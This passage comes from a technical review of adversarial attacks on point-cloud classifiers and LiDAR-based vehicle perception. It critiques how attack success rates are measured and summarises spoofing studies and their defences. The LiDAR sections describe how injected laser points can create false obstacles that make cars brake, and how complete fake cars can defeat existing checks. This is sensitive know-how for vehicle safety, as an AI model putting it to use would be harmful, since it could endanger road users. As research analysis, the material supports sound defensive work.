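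AE-OT discards a noise vector only if all the neighbouring planes it checks meet the object's own plane at a large angle. NoPain needs only one such neighbour to treat a noise vector as lying near a boundary, so it can include more of them. The algorithm is supposed to output one attack cloud per object, but Li and colleagues give no rule for objects without a suitable neighbour. If they skipped those objects, the success rates exclude the hardest ones to mix.

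Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Mustafi criticises the one in AE-OT as hard to interpret and tune. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their supplement that the best τ varies a lot between datasets, and plan to develop a method that sets it automatically.

### Blending two codes

After choosing a neighbour, NoPain takes a weighted average of the two codes:

ŷ = λᵢ yᵢ + λₖ yₖ

Each of the two weights is proportional to the reciprocal of the distance from the noise vector x to the centre of the corresponding cell, and the weights add up to 1. Li and colleagues estimate each centre by averaging the noise samples in that cell.

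Suppose x is at a distance of 1 from the centre of its own cell, which belongs to a stool, and 3 from the centre of a lamp's cell. The reciprocals are 1 and 1/3, and dividing each by their sum of 4/3 gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. If the stool's code is (4, 0) and the lamp's is (−2, 4), the angle between them is 117 degrees, so the pair passes the test for ModelNet40. The blended code is

0.75 · (4, 0) + 0.25 · (−2, 4) = (2.5, 1)

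The decoder turns this code into the attack cloud. No search follows, and no classifier checks the result.

The original object does not always get the larger weight, because the weights depend on the distances to the cell centres, while the heights of the planes determine which cell the noise falls in. Suppose the noise comes from a standard bell curve divided equally among three cells. A value of 0.5 then belongs to the top cell, but it is 0.59 away from that cell's centre and only 0.50 away from the middle cell's centre, so the original gets a weight of 0.46 and the blended code is closer to the neighbour's code than to the original's.

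Li and colleagues attribute the attack's success to unnatural characteristics of the blended shapes, which a classifier trained on the original data cannot recognise accurately. This could explain why several networks fail on the same cloud, but it also gives reason to doubt which object the cloud shows. Their overview figure pairs stools with lamps and plants with flower pots, and a mixture of a plant and a flower pot may have no definite true label.

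Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, use the same kind of boundary for a different purpose. They decode images from near it and treat them as ambiguous inputs on which classifiers tend to be too confident. They then train classifiers with these images to reduce that overconfidence. Low confidence would be a better response to such an input than any particular label.

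### Results without a defence

Li and colleagues tested NoPain with two existing autoencoders, one based on PointFlow and one with a diffusion model as its decoder. They compared it with five other attacks, all of which used PointNet++ as the surrogate. SI-Adv, which shifts points within planes that touch the object's surface, did best among these on average. The table also includes AdvPC, the autoencoder attack by Hamdi and colleagues:

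| Dataset | Attack | PointNet | PointConv | DGCNN | PCT | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40 | NoPain, diffusion decoder | 100% | 82.8% | 88.7% | 85.7% | 0.026 |
| ModelNet40 | NoPain, PointFlow | 97.7% | 72.2% | 88.6% | 81.7% | 0.028 |
| ModelNet40 | SI-Adv | 54.5% | 69.5% | 67.3% | 91.3% | 8.9 |
| ModelNet40 | AdvPC | 13.0% | 30.0% | 23.3% | 15.8% | 6.2 |
| ShapeNet Part | NoPain, diffusion decoder | 71.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% | 53.3% | 0.032 |
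| ShapeNet Part | NoPain, PointFlow | 65.2% | 62.5% | 61.8% | 60.0% | 0.019 |
| ShapeNet Part | SI-Adv | 19.1% | 77.2% | 18.9% | 26.9% | 11.4 |
| ShapeNet Part | AdvPC | 5.0% | 22.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 15.8 |

With the diffusion decoder, NoPain averages 89% on ModelNet40, compared with 71% for SI-Adv, and 66% on ShapeNet Part, compared with 36%. SI-Adv still does better against PCT on ModelNet40 and against PointConv on ShapeNet Part, so a surrogate can help. NoPain's advantage is that it works fairly well against all four networks.

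The lower rates on ShapeNet Part may be partly due to it having only 16 classes. ModelNet40 has 40, including similar ones such as plants and flower pots, so a small change may be enough to move an object from one class to another. The ShapeNet Part classifiers also make fewer mistakes to begin with, since Li and colleagues trained them to an accuracy above 95%. The lower threshold may also contribute, because it lets NoPain mix objects that are more alike.

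NoPain is much faster than the other attacks because it needs no search. It takes 0.026 seconds per example, compared with about a minute for the strongest version of 3DAdvDiff, although the hardware may differ. This apparently excludes the time needed to solve the transport problem, which the attacker does once for the whole collection, and to train the autoencoder.

The success rates do not show how much the mixing contributes. An autoencoder never reproduces a shape exactly, so classifiers may mislabel some objects merely because they have been encoded and decoded. Encoding and decoding every object without mixing in a second one would measure this, but the paper's tables include no such test. The supplement does provide indirect evidence. PointNet made more errors on both datasets when Li and colleagues gave the neighbour's code a larger weight, so mixing has some effect.

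It is less clear whether the attack needs optimal transport. Li and colleagues varied the threshold, the number of neighbours and the weights, but they did not replace the transport map with a simpler method, such as averaging the codes of two randomly chosen objects from different classes. If that worked just as well, the attack's success would come from mixing dissimilar objects, and the singular boundaries would add little.

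The no-box label also needs qualifying, because although NoPain generates the clouds without a classifier, Li and colleagues tuned τ and the number of neighbours on PointNet, one of the four targets. They chose values that gave a high success rate and an acceptable distance. A real no-box attacker could not tune the attack this way, and would have trouble guessing τ because it differs so much between the two datasets. The results for the other three networks are better evidence of how well the attack works on an unknown classifier, although they depend on the same settings.

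The supplement also claims that NoPain had the highest success rate in a comparison on ScanObjectNN, the dataset of real indoor objects, but the table of results is missing.

### Small distances without a limit

Li and colleagues define their task as in a bounded attack: finding a misclassified cloud at a small distance from the original. But the algorithm never compares the decoded cloud with the original, so it doesn't reject clouds that differ too much. Li and colleagues measure the Chamfer distance only after the attack, and only for the clouds that succeeded. They chose τ partly to keep the average distance low, but this doesn't limit the distance for any individual cloud. NoPain is therefore an unbounded attack by the definition used here.

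Li and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They claim in their supplement that the perturbations are imperceptible, but they explain in its limitations section that the method cannot guarantee this because it does not constrain the reconstruction error. Some outputs contain noticeable outliers.

With the diffusion decoder, the measured Chamfer distances on ModelNet40 look small, at 0.0022 to 0.0027, about the same as for SI-Adv. But distances of this size may still allow visible changes in shape, since on a rough comparison, PVD's unguided chair completions averaged only slightly more, at 0.0032.

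### A bounded alternative

Tang, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) introduced the Compact Subspace Attack (CoSA) in *Rethinking Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Point Clouds from a Compact Subspace Perspective*. CoSA also changes latent codes but keeps a limit on the distance. Like most transfer attacks, it needs a surrogate classifier. The idea is that changes to features shared by many objects of a class are more likely to transfer than changes to the details of one object.

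CoSA first encodes each object as a list of 384 numbers. For every class, it groups the codes into five clusters and uses their centres as prototypes, such as five typical chairs. It then approximates the code z of a particular chair by a weighted sum of the chair prototypes:

z ≈ Dα

The columns of D are the prototypes and α contains their weights. A penalty on the size of the weights favours solutions that use only a few prototypes.

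The attack leaves α fixed and moves the prototypes:

z′ = (D + UΓ)α

U contains three directions in latent space, and Γ determines how far each prototype moves along each of them. Restricting the changes to three shared directions makes it harder for the attack to exploit small quirks of the surrogate. The search adjusts U and Γ over 2,000 steps to make the surrogate mislabel the decoded cloud, with a penalty on the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Finally, CoSA clips the cloud so that no coordinate differs from the original by more than 0.18, or 0.45 in a second set of experiments. Clipping requires pairing each decoded point with an original one, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how they do this.

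With PointNet as the surrogate and a limit of 0.18, CoSA misled DGCNN in 55.1% of cases on ModelNet40, PCT in 48.8% and PointMamba, a newer network, in 62.7%. The best earlier attack in the comparison reached 39.3% against DGCNN. The prototypes account for most of the improvement. An attack on the latent codes that neither used prototypes nor limited the changes to a few common directions averaged 23% across the three networks. Limiting the directions raised this to 27%, using prototypes to 53%, and doing both to 56%. Some of these errors may come from the prototypes, because a mixture of five typical chairs cannot reproduce every chair accurately. The paper's tables do not include results for unattacked mixtures.

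Tang and colleagues cite NoPain but do not test it. Both papers attack DGCNN and PCT on ModelNet40, where NoPain's success rates of 88.7% and 85.7% are more than 30 percentage points higher than CoSA's. The classifiers and test conditions may differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap, because AdvPC has nearly the same results in both papers (23.3% and 22.4% against DGCNN, 15.8% and 16.3% against PCT) even though the surrogates were different. CoSA takes about ten seconds per example, several hundred times as long as NoPain.

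Raising CoSA's limit from 0.18 to 0.45 increased its average success rate only from 56% to 59%, so the bound probably explains little of the gap. The distance penalty probably restrains the shapes more than the clipping does, since transfer fell when Tang and colleagues made the penalty stronger. The two attacks also move the codes differently. CoSA rebuilds a chair from chair prototypes and then makes the smallest shift it can, while NoPain mixes in an object chosen for being dissimilar, presumably often from another class. This probably makes NoPain's clouds harder for both people and networks to classify.

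## What the reported success rates measure

AdvGCGAN, 3DAdvDiff and NoPain each misled at least one classifier in more than 99% of cases. These figures are hard to compare because the attacks start from different material and were evaluated with different methods for assigning the true label and judging realism.

| | AdvGCGAN | 3DAdvDiff | NoPain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Random noise and a class label | 200 points of a real object, plus noise | Latent codes of two real objects |
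| Classifier access | Parameters of the target, during training | Gradients of one or three surrogates | None to make a cloud, but PointNet to tune the settings |
| Remaining limits | None on the distance; two loss terms discourage stray and unevenly spread points | Fixed fragment; guidance clipped at 0.16 per coordinate | None on the decoded cloud |
| Source of the true label | The requested class, with an auxiliary classifier as judge | The class of the object that supplied the fragment | The first of the two objects |
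| Measure of realism | COV, MMD and JSD against real clouds | Distance from the same completion without guidance | Chamfer distance from the first object, for successful clouds only |
| Data | ShapeNet, mainly chairs | ShapeNet aeroplanes, chairs and cars; large ModelNet40 classes | ModelNet40 and ShapeNet Part |

### Nobody checked the labels

A misclassification counts as an attack only if a person would still give the cloud its intended label. Dai and colleagues assume that a cloud shows the class they requested, and Dai and Xiao assume that a completed chair fragment is a chair. Li and colleagues' formal goal for NoPain requires only that the classifier's prediction change between the original and the attack cloud, regardless of the true label. It would count as a success if PointNet first misclassified a stool as a chair and then labelled the altered version "stool".

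Neither the 3DAdvDiff paper nor its supplement reports any labelling by people, and neither do the main papers on AdvGCGAN and NoPain. Song and colleagues had crowd workers label their generated images, so the idea was available. Without such labels, one can only put limits on the real success rate. Let s be the share of clouds to which the classifier does not give the intended label, and v the share to which people would give it. The share g that meets both conditions then lies in the range

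s + v − 1 ≤ g ≤ the smaller of s and v

AdvGCGAN has a reported success rate of 94.3% against PointNet. If people recognised 80% of its clouds as chairs, between 74.3% and 80% of the clouds would be real successes. NoPain has a reported rate of 100% against PointNet on ModelNet40, so its real success rate equals the share of its blended shapes in which people still see the original object. If people saw it in only half of them, the real rate would be 50%. When the reported rate is near 100%, the real rate depends almost entirely on the share of clouds that people still recognise, which nobody has measured.

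(The classifier could also be wrong about a shape that has changed class, for example if a chair has turned into a stool and the classifier calls it a sofa. The unbounded definition includes such errors, but counting them also requires human labels.)

Research on images has a similar gap. In *How Real Is Real?*, Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues (2024) surveyed unrestricted image attacks and concluded that the field needed more human evaluation. They proposed a standard procedure for it, and *SCOOTER* (2025) reports a test with 346 participants and more than 34,000 ratings. All six attacks tested, three that change colours and three that use diffusion models, failed to produce imperceptible images.

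That test measures whether an image looks real, not what it shows. A generator asked for a chair may produce a realistic stool, or a clumsy chair that nobody would mistake for a scan of a real one but everyone would call a chair. A study of point clouds would have to ask people to choose a class or say that they can't tell, and include unmodified clouds to measure how well people recognize objects from dots on a screen. A random sample of 400 clouds would be enough to estimate v to within about five percentage points.

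NoPain's blended shapes are the hardest to judge. Li and colleagues write that sampling near a singular boundary gives shapes of "mixed categories", and they treat these shapes as adversarial samples. If a mixture of a stool and a lamp is still a stool, the answer "lamp" is an error. If the mixture has become a lamp, that answer is correct, although it counts as a success for the attack. If it is neither, no answer is correct, and the shape falls outside the recognisable inputs to which the definition applies.

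The classifiers' predictions could already help separate these cases. If PointNet labels the mixture "lamp", it may be right, but "aeroplane" is wrong whichever of the two objects a person sees. Counting only predictions that match neither object would give a more conservative success rate without human judges, although it would still include shapes that nobody can recognise. Li and colleagues show the predicted classes for a few examples, but their tables contain only total success rates.

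### An error rate of 99.9% before the attack

Even if every generated chair looked like a chair, the success rate would not show how much the attack contributed, because a classifier can mislabel generated clouds without any attack. The clearest case is PointNet++, which mislabelled about 99.9% of AdvGCGAN's clouds before the generator was trained to attack. Dai and colleagues suspect that the cause is local detail unfamiliar to the classifier.

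If PointNet++ guessed at random among the 16 classes the generator was trained on, it would be wrong about 94% of the time. Its error rate of 99.9% suggests that something in the generated clouds consistently leads it to choose other classes. Isolated points may be part of the reason, because a filter that removes them reduced the error rate on the chairs made for PointNet++ from 99.97% to 35.39%. Most of these chairs apparently had a shape that PointNet++ could recognise once some points were gone.

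A simple control would be to subtract the error rate on ordinary generated shapes:

effect of the attack = error rate on attack clouds − error rate on ordinary clouds from the same generator

For PointNet++, this gives 99.97 − 99.9, or about 0.07 percentage points. The true difference may be smaller, since only the first figure is exact. Nearly all of the reported success therefore seems to come from the gap between generated and real data.

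The result doesn't show that attack training is useless, since such a high baseline leaves it almost nothing to add. Nor does it carry over to the other two classifiers, for which Dai and colleagues give no baseline. Their transfer tests offer a rough substitute, namely the error rate on clouds that the generator made for a different target:

| Target | Error rate on attack clouds | Baseline | Difference |
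|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet++ | 99.97% | About 99.9% (ordinary generated shapes) | About 0.1 points |
| PointNet | 94.34% | 2.13% (clouds made for DGCNN) | 92 points |
| DGCNN | 98.58% | 60.49% (clouds made for PointNet) | 38 points |

On these figures, attack training accounts for nearly all of the success against PointNet. The 38 points for DGCNN are probably an underestimate, because the generator had already learned to distort its shapes to mislead PointNet, and ordinary shapes might cause DGCNN fewer errors. The substitutes cannot replace a proper control, which would run all three classifiers on the output of the first training stage.

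For 3DAdvDiff, the control would require hardly any extra work, because Dai and Xiao already generate unguided versions for their distance measurements. For a fair comparison, the unguided versions should also get 20 attempts per fragment and be selected by the same rule. For NoPain, the baseline would come from objects encoded and decoded without mixing.

However, subtracting the control's error rate doesn't solve the label problem. If attack training turns chairs into stools, the error rate rises, and the subtraction counts the increase as attack success. People need to label both sets of clouds.

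### Corrupted clouds and real scans

Other tests without an attacker can help assess the explanation that PointNet++ fails because of local detail. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (Ren, Pan and Liu, 2022) introduced ModelNet-C, which applies seven kinds of damage to the ModelNet40 test clouds, each at five levels of severity. For each kind of damage, a classifier's score is the sum of its error rates over the five levels divided by the same sum for DGCNN, so a score of 1.2 means 20% more errors than DGCNN.

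| Damage | PointNet | PointNet++ |
|---|---|---|
| Small random shifts of every point | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Loss of random points | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Loss of whole clusters | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| Random stray points | 2.98 | 0.61 |
| Added clusters near the object | 1.59 | 0.99 |
| Small rotations | 1.90 | 1.41 |
| Stretching | 1.27 | 0.87 |

PointNet++ makes about 1.8 times as many errors as PointNet when points are shifted slightly at random, which distorts the local surface but barely changes the overall shape. Missing clusters of points have a similar effect. This supports the explanation by Dai and colleagues. But random stray points cause PointNet++ few problems, so if isolated points cause its errors on the generated chairs, they are probably slightly off the surface rather than scattered through the space around it.

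General sensitivity to local damage is probably only part of the cause. PointNet++ mislabelled 97.70% of the clouds AdvGCGAN made for DGCNN, while PointNet mislabelled 2.13% of them. No corruption in ModelNet-C puts PointNet++ nearly as far behind PointNet, although results summed over five severity levels can hide a larger gap at one level. Any difference in how Dai and colleagues scaled or sampled the real and generated clouds could also matter, since PointNet++ gathers neighbours within a fixed radius.

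A change of data alone can raise the error rate substantially. *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification* (2019) introduced ScanObjectNN, a collection of 2,902 objects from scans of indoor scenes. Its creators checked each object by hand, correcting inconsistent labels and discarding ambiguous objects. They tested classifiers trained on ModelNet40 on the 11 classes shared by both collections, with the background removed. On cleanly cut-out objects, PointNet was wrong 57.7% of the time, PointNet++ 56.4% and DGCNN 50.7%. On the hardest version, in which badly placed boxes cut off parts of the objects, the error rates were 68.9%, 68.0% and 63.2% respectively.

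*Addressing the Sim2Real Gap in Robotic 3D Object Classification* (2019) reports an even lower accuracy of 2.2% for PointNet when trained on ModelNet and tested on objects from ScanNet, another collection of indoor scans. This 97.8% error rate, without any attack, is higher than AdvGCGAN's success rate against PointNet. Some of the smaller objects were poorly separated from their surroundings, and the large difference from the ScanObjectNN result suggests that data preparation matters a lot.

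These tests confirm that unfamiliar data can produce error rates as high as those of an attack. They don't explain why PointNet++ in particular failed on AdvGCGAN's output, since it did about as well as PointNet on real scans. Ren and colleagues point out that scans combine several kinds of damage with differences in style, such as different chair designs, so it is hard to tell which one caused an error. Generated shapes have the same problem, and the deliberate attack is another possible cause.

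A test closer to generated shapes would bend real objects without adding noise. ModelNet40-C, the subject of *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition Against Common Corruptions* (2022), includes this kind of test. *Desensitizing for Improving Corruption Robustness in Point Cloud Classification through Adversarial Training* (2025) lists its 15 kinds of damage, which include smooth deformations and shearing as well as noise, missing parts and simulated LiDAR. Researchers still use such collections, for example in *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026), so an attack paper could easily report a classifier's errors on them alongside its errors on generated clouds.

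### One attack with transfer rates from 1% to 91%

The success rate of a single attack can also vary enormously with the test. SI-Adv is a bounded attack that both NoPain and 3DAdvDiff use for comparison. These are its transfer rates against the three classifiers that appear in both papers as targets and never serve as its surrogate:

| Tested by | Data | Surrogate | DGCNN | PointConv | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
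| Dai and Xiao | ShapeNet, three large classes | PointNet | 1.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Dai and Xiao | ShapeNet, whole test set | PointNet | 10.2% | 11.9% | 8.8% |
| Dai and Xiao | ModelNet40 | PointNet | 30.1% | 58.4% | 36.8% |
| Li and colleagues | ShapeNet Part | PointNet++ | 18.9% | 77.2% | 26.9% |
| Li and colleagues | ModelNet40 | PointNet++ | 67.3% | 69.5% | 91.3% |

SI-Adv's success rate, averaged over Dai and Xiao's seven black-box targets, is 1.4% on the three large ShapeNet classes and 10.2% on the whole test set. The attack and the surrogate are the same in both cases, so most of the increase must come from the smaller classes, where classifiers are easier to mislead.

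Classifiers probably also make more ordinary mistakes on the smaller classes. Dai and Xiao derive the success rate from the target's accuracy, so it includes clouds that the target would have mislabelled anyway. The success rates of two other bounded attacks rise similarly, from 0.9% to 9.2% for PGD and from 0.5% to 7.0% for AdvPC. If ordinary errors on the whole test set were around 7%, they would account for most of the apparent transfer. Subtracting the ordinary error rate would therefore help with bounded attacks too.

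SI-Adv's average success rate is 40.2% on ModelNet40, higher than on ShapeNet. Dai and Xiao attribute the higher rates partly to the makeup of ModelNet40's test set, which has 100 clouds from each of the large classes. That can't be the whole reason, because the rate for chairs alone is also much higher on ModelNet40 (29.9%) than on ShapeNet (1.6%). The amount of training data may matter more. Their ShapeNet classifiers were trained on 31,535 objects, about three times as many as ModelNet40 provides.

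The remaining difference is between the two ModelNet40 tests, where the average success rate over the three classifiers in the table is 42% with PointNet as the surrogate and 76% with PointNet++. PointNet processes each point separately, while PointNet++ and the three targets also use neighbouring points, so an attack made for PointNet++ may exploit weaknesses it shares with the targets. But Dai and Xiao also limited the attack to changes of 0.16 per coordinate, while Li and colleagues used its default settings and did not state a limit. The two teams may have tested different classes and used differently trained classifiers too, so one cannot attribute the whole increase to the surrogate.

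The ranking of attacks depends on the dataset. PF-Attack transfers better than SI-Adv on ShapeNet chairs (5.5% compared with 1.6%), but SI-Adv transfers better on ModelNet40 chairs (29.9% compared with 18.5%). A new attack that beats an old one by ten or twenty points on a single dataset may therefore not be better in general.

### Does the cause of an error matter?

A proponent of these attacks could reply that misclassifying a plausible generated shape is still a failure. A chair classifier should recognise a new chair whether a furniture maker or a neural network designed it, and the unbounded definition does not exclude unfamiliar data. On this view, the PointNet++ result is even more worrying than a successful attack, because anyone with an ordinary generator could produce the errors without knowing anything about the classifier.

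AdvGCGAN's transfer results give this reply some support. By the same calculation as for human labels, at least 95.6% of the clouds made for DGCNN got the requested label from PointNet and a different one from PointNet++. PointNet's labels can't replace a person's, but they make it more likely that these clouds do look like chairs and that PointNet++ misclassified them.

So the control does not justify dismissing such errors. It separates the classifier's weakness from the attack's contribution because the two need different remedies. More varied training data can greatly reduce errors from unfamiliar data. In *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, training PointNet++ on real scans instead of ModelNet40 cut its error rate on cleanly cut-out objects from 56.4% to 15.7%, although the model trained on real scans was tested on 15 classes rather than 11. An attacker who searches for new errors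 after each round of training is harder to stop.

### Realism in a bounded attack

*TOPO-ADV* (Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues, 2026) aims for realistic attack clouds by shifting the points of a real cloud instead of generating a new object. The attack has white-box access to the classifier and also tries to change the object's topology, meaning its separate parts, loops and enclosed cavities. Persistent homology finds these features by growing a ball around each point and recording the ball size at which each feature appears and disappears. As the balls grow, they merge into connected parts, close into loops and eventually fill them. A loop that lasts over a wide range of sizes, such as the one around the opening under an armrest, probably belongs to the object.

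The attack minimises a weighted sum of misclassification, topology and geometry losses. The geometry loss penalises distance from the original, changes in the direction and curvature of the surface, and uneven movement of neighbouring points. After each step, the attack also removes the part of every shift that points away from the surface. For example, a point on a flat seat can slide sideways but cannot rise. This keeps the seat flat, although a point at the edge could still slide out into empty space.

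On ModelNet40, the attack misled PointNet in 99.86% of cases and DGCNN in 100%. The topology term seems to contribute little to this. Its weight in the total loss is 0.001, compared with 10 for misclassification and 5 for geometry, and the misclassification loss alone misled PointNet 99.19% of the time. On the hardest version of ScanObjectNN, the success rate was 100% for both networks. In the original benchmark, PointNet and DGCNN mislabelled 31.8% and 21.9% of the objects in that version without any attack, so unless Nampoothiry and colleagues left out such objects, the 100% rate also includes ordinary errors.

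The attack is formally bounded, but each point can move up to 0.55 from its original position, more than half the radius of the sphere into which researchers usually scale an object. Raising this limit to 1.0 hardly changed the results, so the shape must stay intact mostly because of the penalties and the restriction to the surface.

The attack hardly moves most points but moves a few a long way. On ModelNet40, the average Chamfer distance, computed from unsquared distances, is only 0.0024, while the Hausdorff distance is 0.23. The points also remain much more evenly spread than with the ten other attacks in the comparison. The attack is weaker at preserving curvature, which it changed more than any of the others did when targeting DGCNN on ShapeNet Part. Nampoothiry and colleagues call the adversarial clouds geometrically indistinguishable from the originals, but they report no test with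 people, who might notice the few points that moved far.

Topo-ADV leaves nearly all the points in place, so its labels are much better justified than those of the three generative attacks. But like other bounded attacks, it cannot show how a classifier would handle a chair of a new design.

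## LiDAR perception in vehicles

AdvGCGAN, 3DAdvDiff and NoPain feed coordinates directly to a classifier. A vehicle's software gets its coordinates from a LiDAR sensor, so an attacker on the street has to influence what the sensor measures, either by sending false light signals into it or by placing an object in its view. Researchers have tested both methods with real sensors.

### What the sensor records

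A LiDAR sensor sends out a short laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. If the echo arrives after a time t, the distance to the surface is

r = c · t / 2

where c is the speed of light. An echo after 67 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) puts the surface 10 m away, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the point by 15 cm.

The sensor's design fixes the directions in which it measures distance. The VLP-16, an older model used in most of the early attack studies, has 16 lasers spaced 2° apart vertically and rotates them in a full circle, taking a measurement every 0.1° to 0.4°. At a distance of 10 m, neighbouring rows of points are about 35 cm apart. With a horizontal step of 0.2°, a chair 1 m tall and 0.5 m wide with a solid side facing the sensor would return about three rows of 14 points at that distance, or roughly 40 in total. At 20 m, it would return only about 10.

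Each LiDAR beam normally records the nearest surface in its path, so the sensor gets no points from an object's far side or from anything hidden behind it. The point clouds in the generative attacks had about 2,000 points spread over the whole object, with no background and at a standard size. Classifiers trained on such complete objects already do badly on real indoor scans, and a chair with 40 points on one side is probably even harder to classify.

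### Finding objects in a scan

A vehicle's software has to find objects as well as classify them. A detector draws a 3D box around each object in the scan and labels its type. A tracker then links the boxes from successive scans to estimate how each object is moving, and a planner decides whether to brake or steer.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou et al., 2019) describes these steps in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. Apollo first uses a map to discard points that are not on the road. It then divides the area within 60 m into a grid of 512 × 512 cells, seen from above, and summarises the points in each cell with eight numbers, such as their count, mean height and maximum height. A neural network estimates how likely each cell is to belong to an obstacle, and Apollo groups the cells into objects.

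If the grid extends 60 m in every direction, each cell is about 23 cm wide. A small change to an object's surface may mislead PointNet++ but would often be lost in the summary of each cell. Other detectors keep more detail. PointRCNN works on individual points, while PointPillars divides the scene into vertical columns. PointPillars follows the general design of VoxelNet, which runs a small PointNet in each cell. PointNet's weaknesses could therefore affect a vehicle, but causing a classifier to mislabel an object such as a chair is only weak evidence that they do.

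Attacks on vehicles try to make the detector report an obstacle that isn't there (injection) or miss one that is (removal). They target these errors because confusing two kinds of object may not matter much on the road, where a car should brake for a van as well as for a truck.

### False points from a laser

In a spoofing attack, the attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor, which registers them as echoes of its own pulses. Cao and colleagues wanted Apollo to detect a false obstacle about 5 m ahead, close enough to make a car brake hard. On a VLP-16 in their laboratory, they could reliably inject about 60 points across 8° of the sensor's view. They added these points to scans recorded on streets in California and ran the result through Apollo. Apollo did not detect a false obstacle, even when they tried 100 angles and 100 random shapes.

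They then used their knowledge of the network to search for a better arrangement. In simplified form, the search minimises

L( x ⊕ Φ(T′) ), with T′ in A

Here x contains the cell summaries of the original scan, and T′ is the set of false points. Φ turns the false points into cell summaries, and ⊕ merges them with x. The loss L is low when Apollo detects the obstacle the attacker wants. A contains every set of false points that the attacker's laser can produce.

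Ordinary optimisation succeeded only 30% of the time because it often got stuck in poor solutions. Sampling many positions and angles as starting points raised the success rate to around 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake suddenly and kept another from leaving a traffic light. Two important limits are that the attack required white-box access and that Cao and colleagues combined the false points with the street scans on a computer.

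In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) investigated using electromagnetic interference, instead of lasers, to manipulate a LiDAR sensor's output.

### Geometry in place of a norm

An injected obstacle has no original object to stay close to. If a beam would normally hit a wall 50 m away but the sensor records a false point at 5 m, the point has moved 45 m. No sensible perturbation bound would allow this, so the attack is unbounded in the sense used here. Instead, the set A limits the attack, and it depends on the sensor and the laser.

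Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, model the position of a false point as

P(x) = x + δ · x/‖x‖

where x is the position the attacker wants, with the sensor at the origin, and x/‖x‖ is the direction of the beam. δ is the attacker's timing error converted into metres. The error can only move the point towards the sensor or away from it, because the beam's direction is fixed. A digital attack on 60 points can change all 180 coordinates. An injection attack can choose 60 distances and, within limits, the beams on which to place the points.

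A whole object from AdvGCGAN would not match what a LiDAR sensor could see from one position. Some of its 2,048 points lie on the far side, where the near side should block the beam, and most of the others lie between beams. An attacker would have to reduce the object to what the sensor could see, and the remaining points might no longer mislead the classifier.

*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) points out that attacks from outside the sensor also require continuous interaction with it. Spoofing needs precise aim and timing, which are hard to maintain when the target is moving. The paper is about malware inside the sensor that an attacker activates remotely. Malware that could rewrite the sensor's output might avoid the geometric limits, but it would have less need for a carefully designed shape, since it could delete a pedestrian's points.

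### Cars with too few points

A real car 5 m away produces around 2,000 points, yet 60 can be enough to fool a detector. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) suspected that this was because real cars can also produce very few points when they are far away or partly hidden by another vehicle.

To test this, they took 100 partly hidden cars from KITTI, a collection of street scans, and moved their points to a spot 5 to 8 m in front of the sensor, with nothing in between. PointPillars, PointRCNN and a newer version of Apollo still detected all of them, and in 99.5% of cases the confidence score changed by less than 10%. Cars taken from more than 30 m away gave almost the same result. The detectors recognised incomplete cars without checking whether occlusion or distance could explain the missing points.

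An attacker who knows nothing about the network can exploit this by injecting the points of a partly hidden car. With more than 60 points, the attack succeeded over 80% of the time against all three detectors. The point clouds that Cao and colleagues optimised against a single network were a less effective black-box attack, since none of 20 that fooled Apollo also fooled PointPillars or PointRCNN.

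Sun and colleagues ran these tests mostly digitally, inserting the false points into recorded scans within the 200 points and 10° they could achieve on a VLP-16. They did only preliminary experiments with a laser. They also added false cars to the detectors' training data, which lowered the attack's success rate from 83.6% to 70.1% for PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% for PointRCNN, but accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10%.

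### Checking what lies behind a car

Sun and colleagues also built a defence, CARLO, that checks whether a detected car blocks the beams a solid car should block. It calculates

g = points behind the box / all points in the directions that the box covers

Suppose the box covers 2,000 beams, and each returns a point. A real car stops 1,900 of them, and the other 100 pass through its windows and hit something behind it, so g is 5%. If the car is just 60 false points, the other 1,940 beams hit the road or buildings behind it, and g is 97%.

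For unclear cases, CARLO also estimates how much of the box is empty space that beams have crossed. This second check is more reliable but takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle. Using it only when necessary reduces the average to 8.5 milliseconds. CARLO cut the attack's mean success rate to 5.5%. It rarely rejected real cars, and those it rejected were at least 40 m away.

A second defence, called sequential view fusion, changes the detector itself. It first processes the scan as seen from the sensor's position, where the points of a sparse fake car appear next to the background visible between them. One network estimates how likely each point is to belong to a vehicle, and a second uses these estimates to find the cars. The mean attack success rate fell to 2.3%. Average precision, KITTI's measure of detection accuracy, dropped slightly, from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars on cars of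 moderate difficulty.

Both defences also withstood attacks designed with knowledge of how they worked. However, all these attackers could inject at most 200 points. With a better laser setup, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80° on the same sensor model, enough to form the outline of a car or a person. Individual points were off by about 10 cm, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 cm between scans. The survey *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes another attack, PLA-LiDAR, that also injected thousands of points with a chosen shape and location.

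If the attacker in the example fills 1,900 beams instead of 60, g is 5%, the same as for the real car. Sato and colleagues therefore argue that a complete false car can defeat CARLO, sequential view fusion and Shadow-Catcher, a defence that examines the shadows behind objects.

A complete false car is also a different kind of attack from a sparse one. The 60-point version exploits a detector error, because a fully visible car at that distance would return more points. With thousands of well-placed points, a person looking at the scan would see a car too. The detector labels the point cloud correctly, but there is no car on the road. This attacker doesn't need a generator that produces misclassified shapes, because they want the detector to recognise an ordinary car.

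### Random timing and coded pulses

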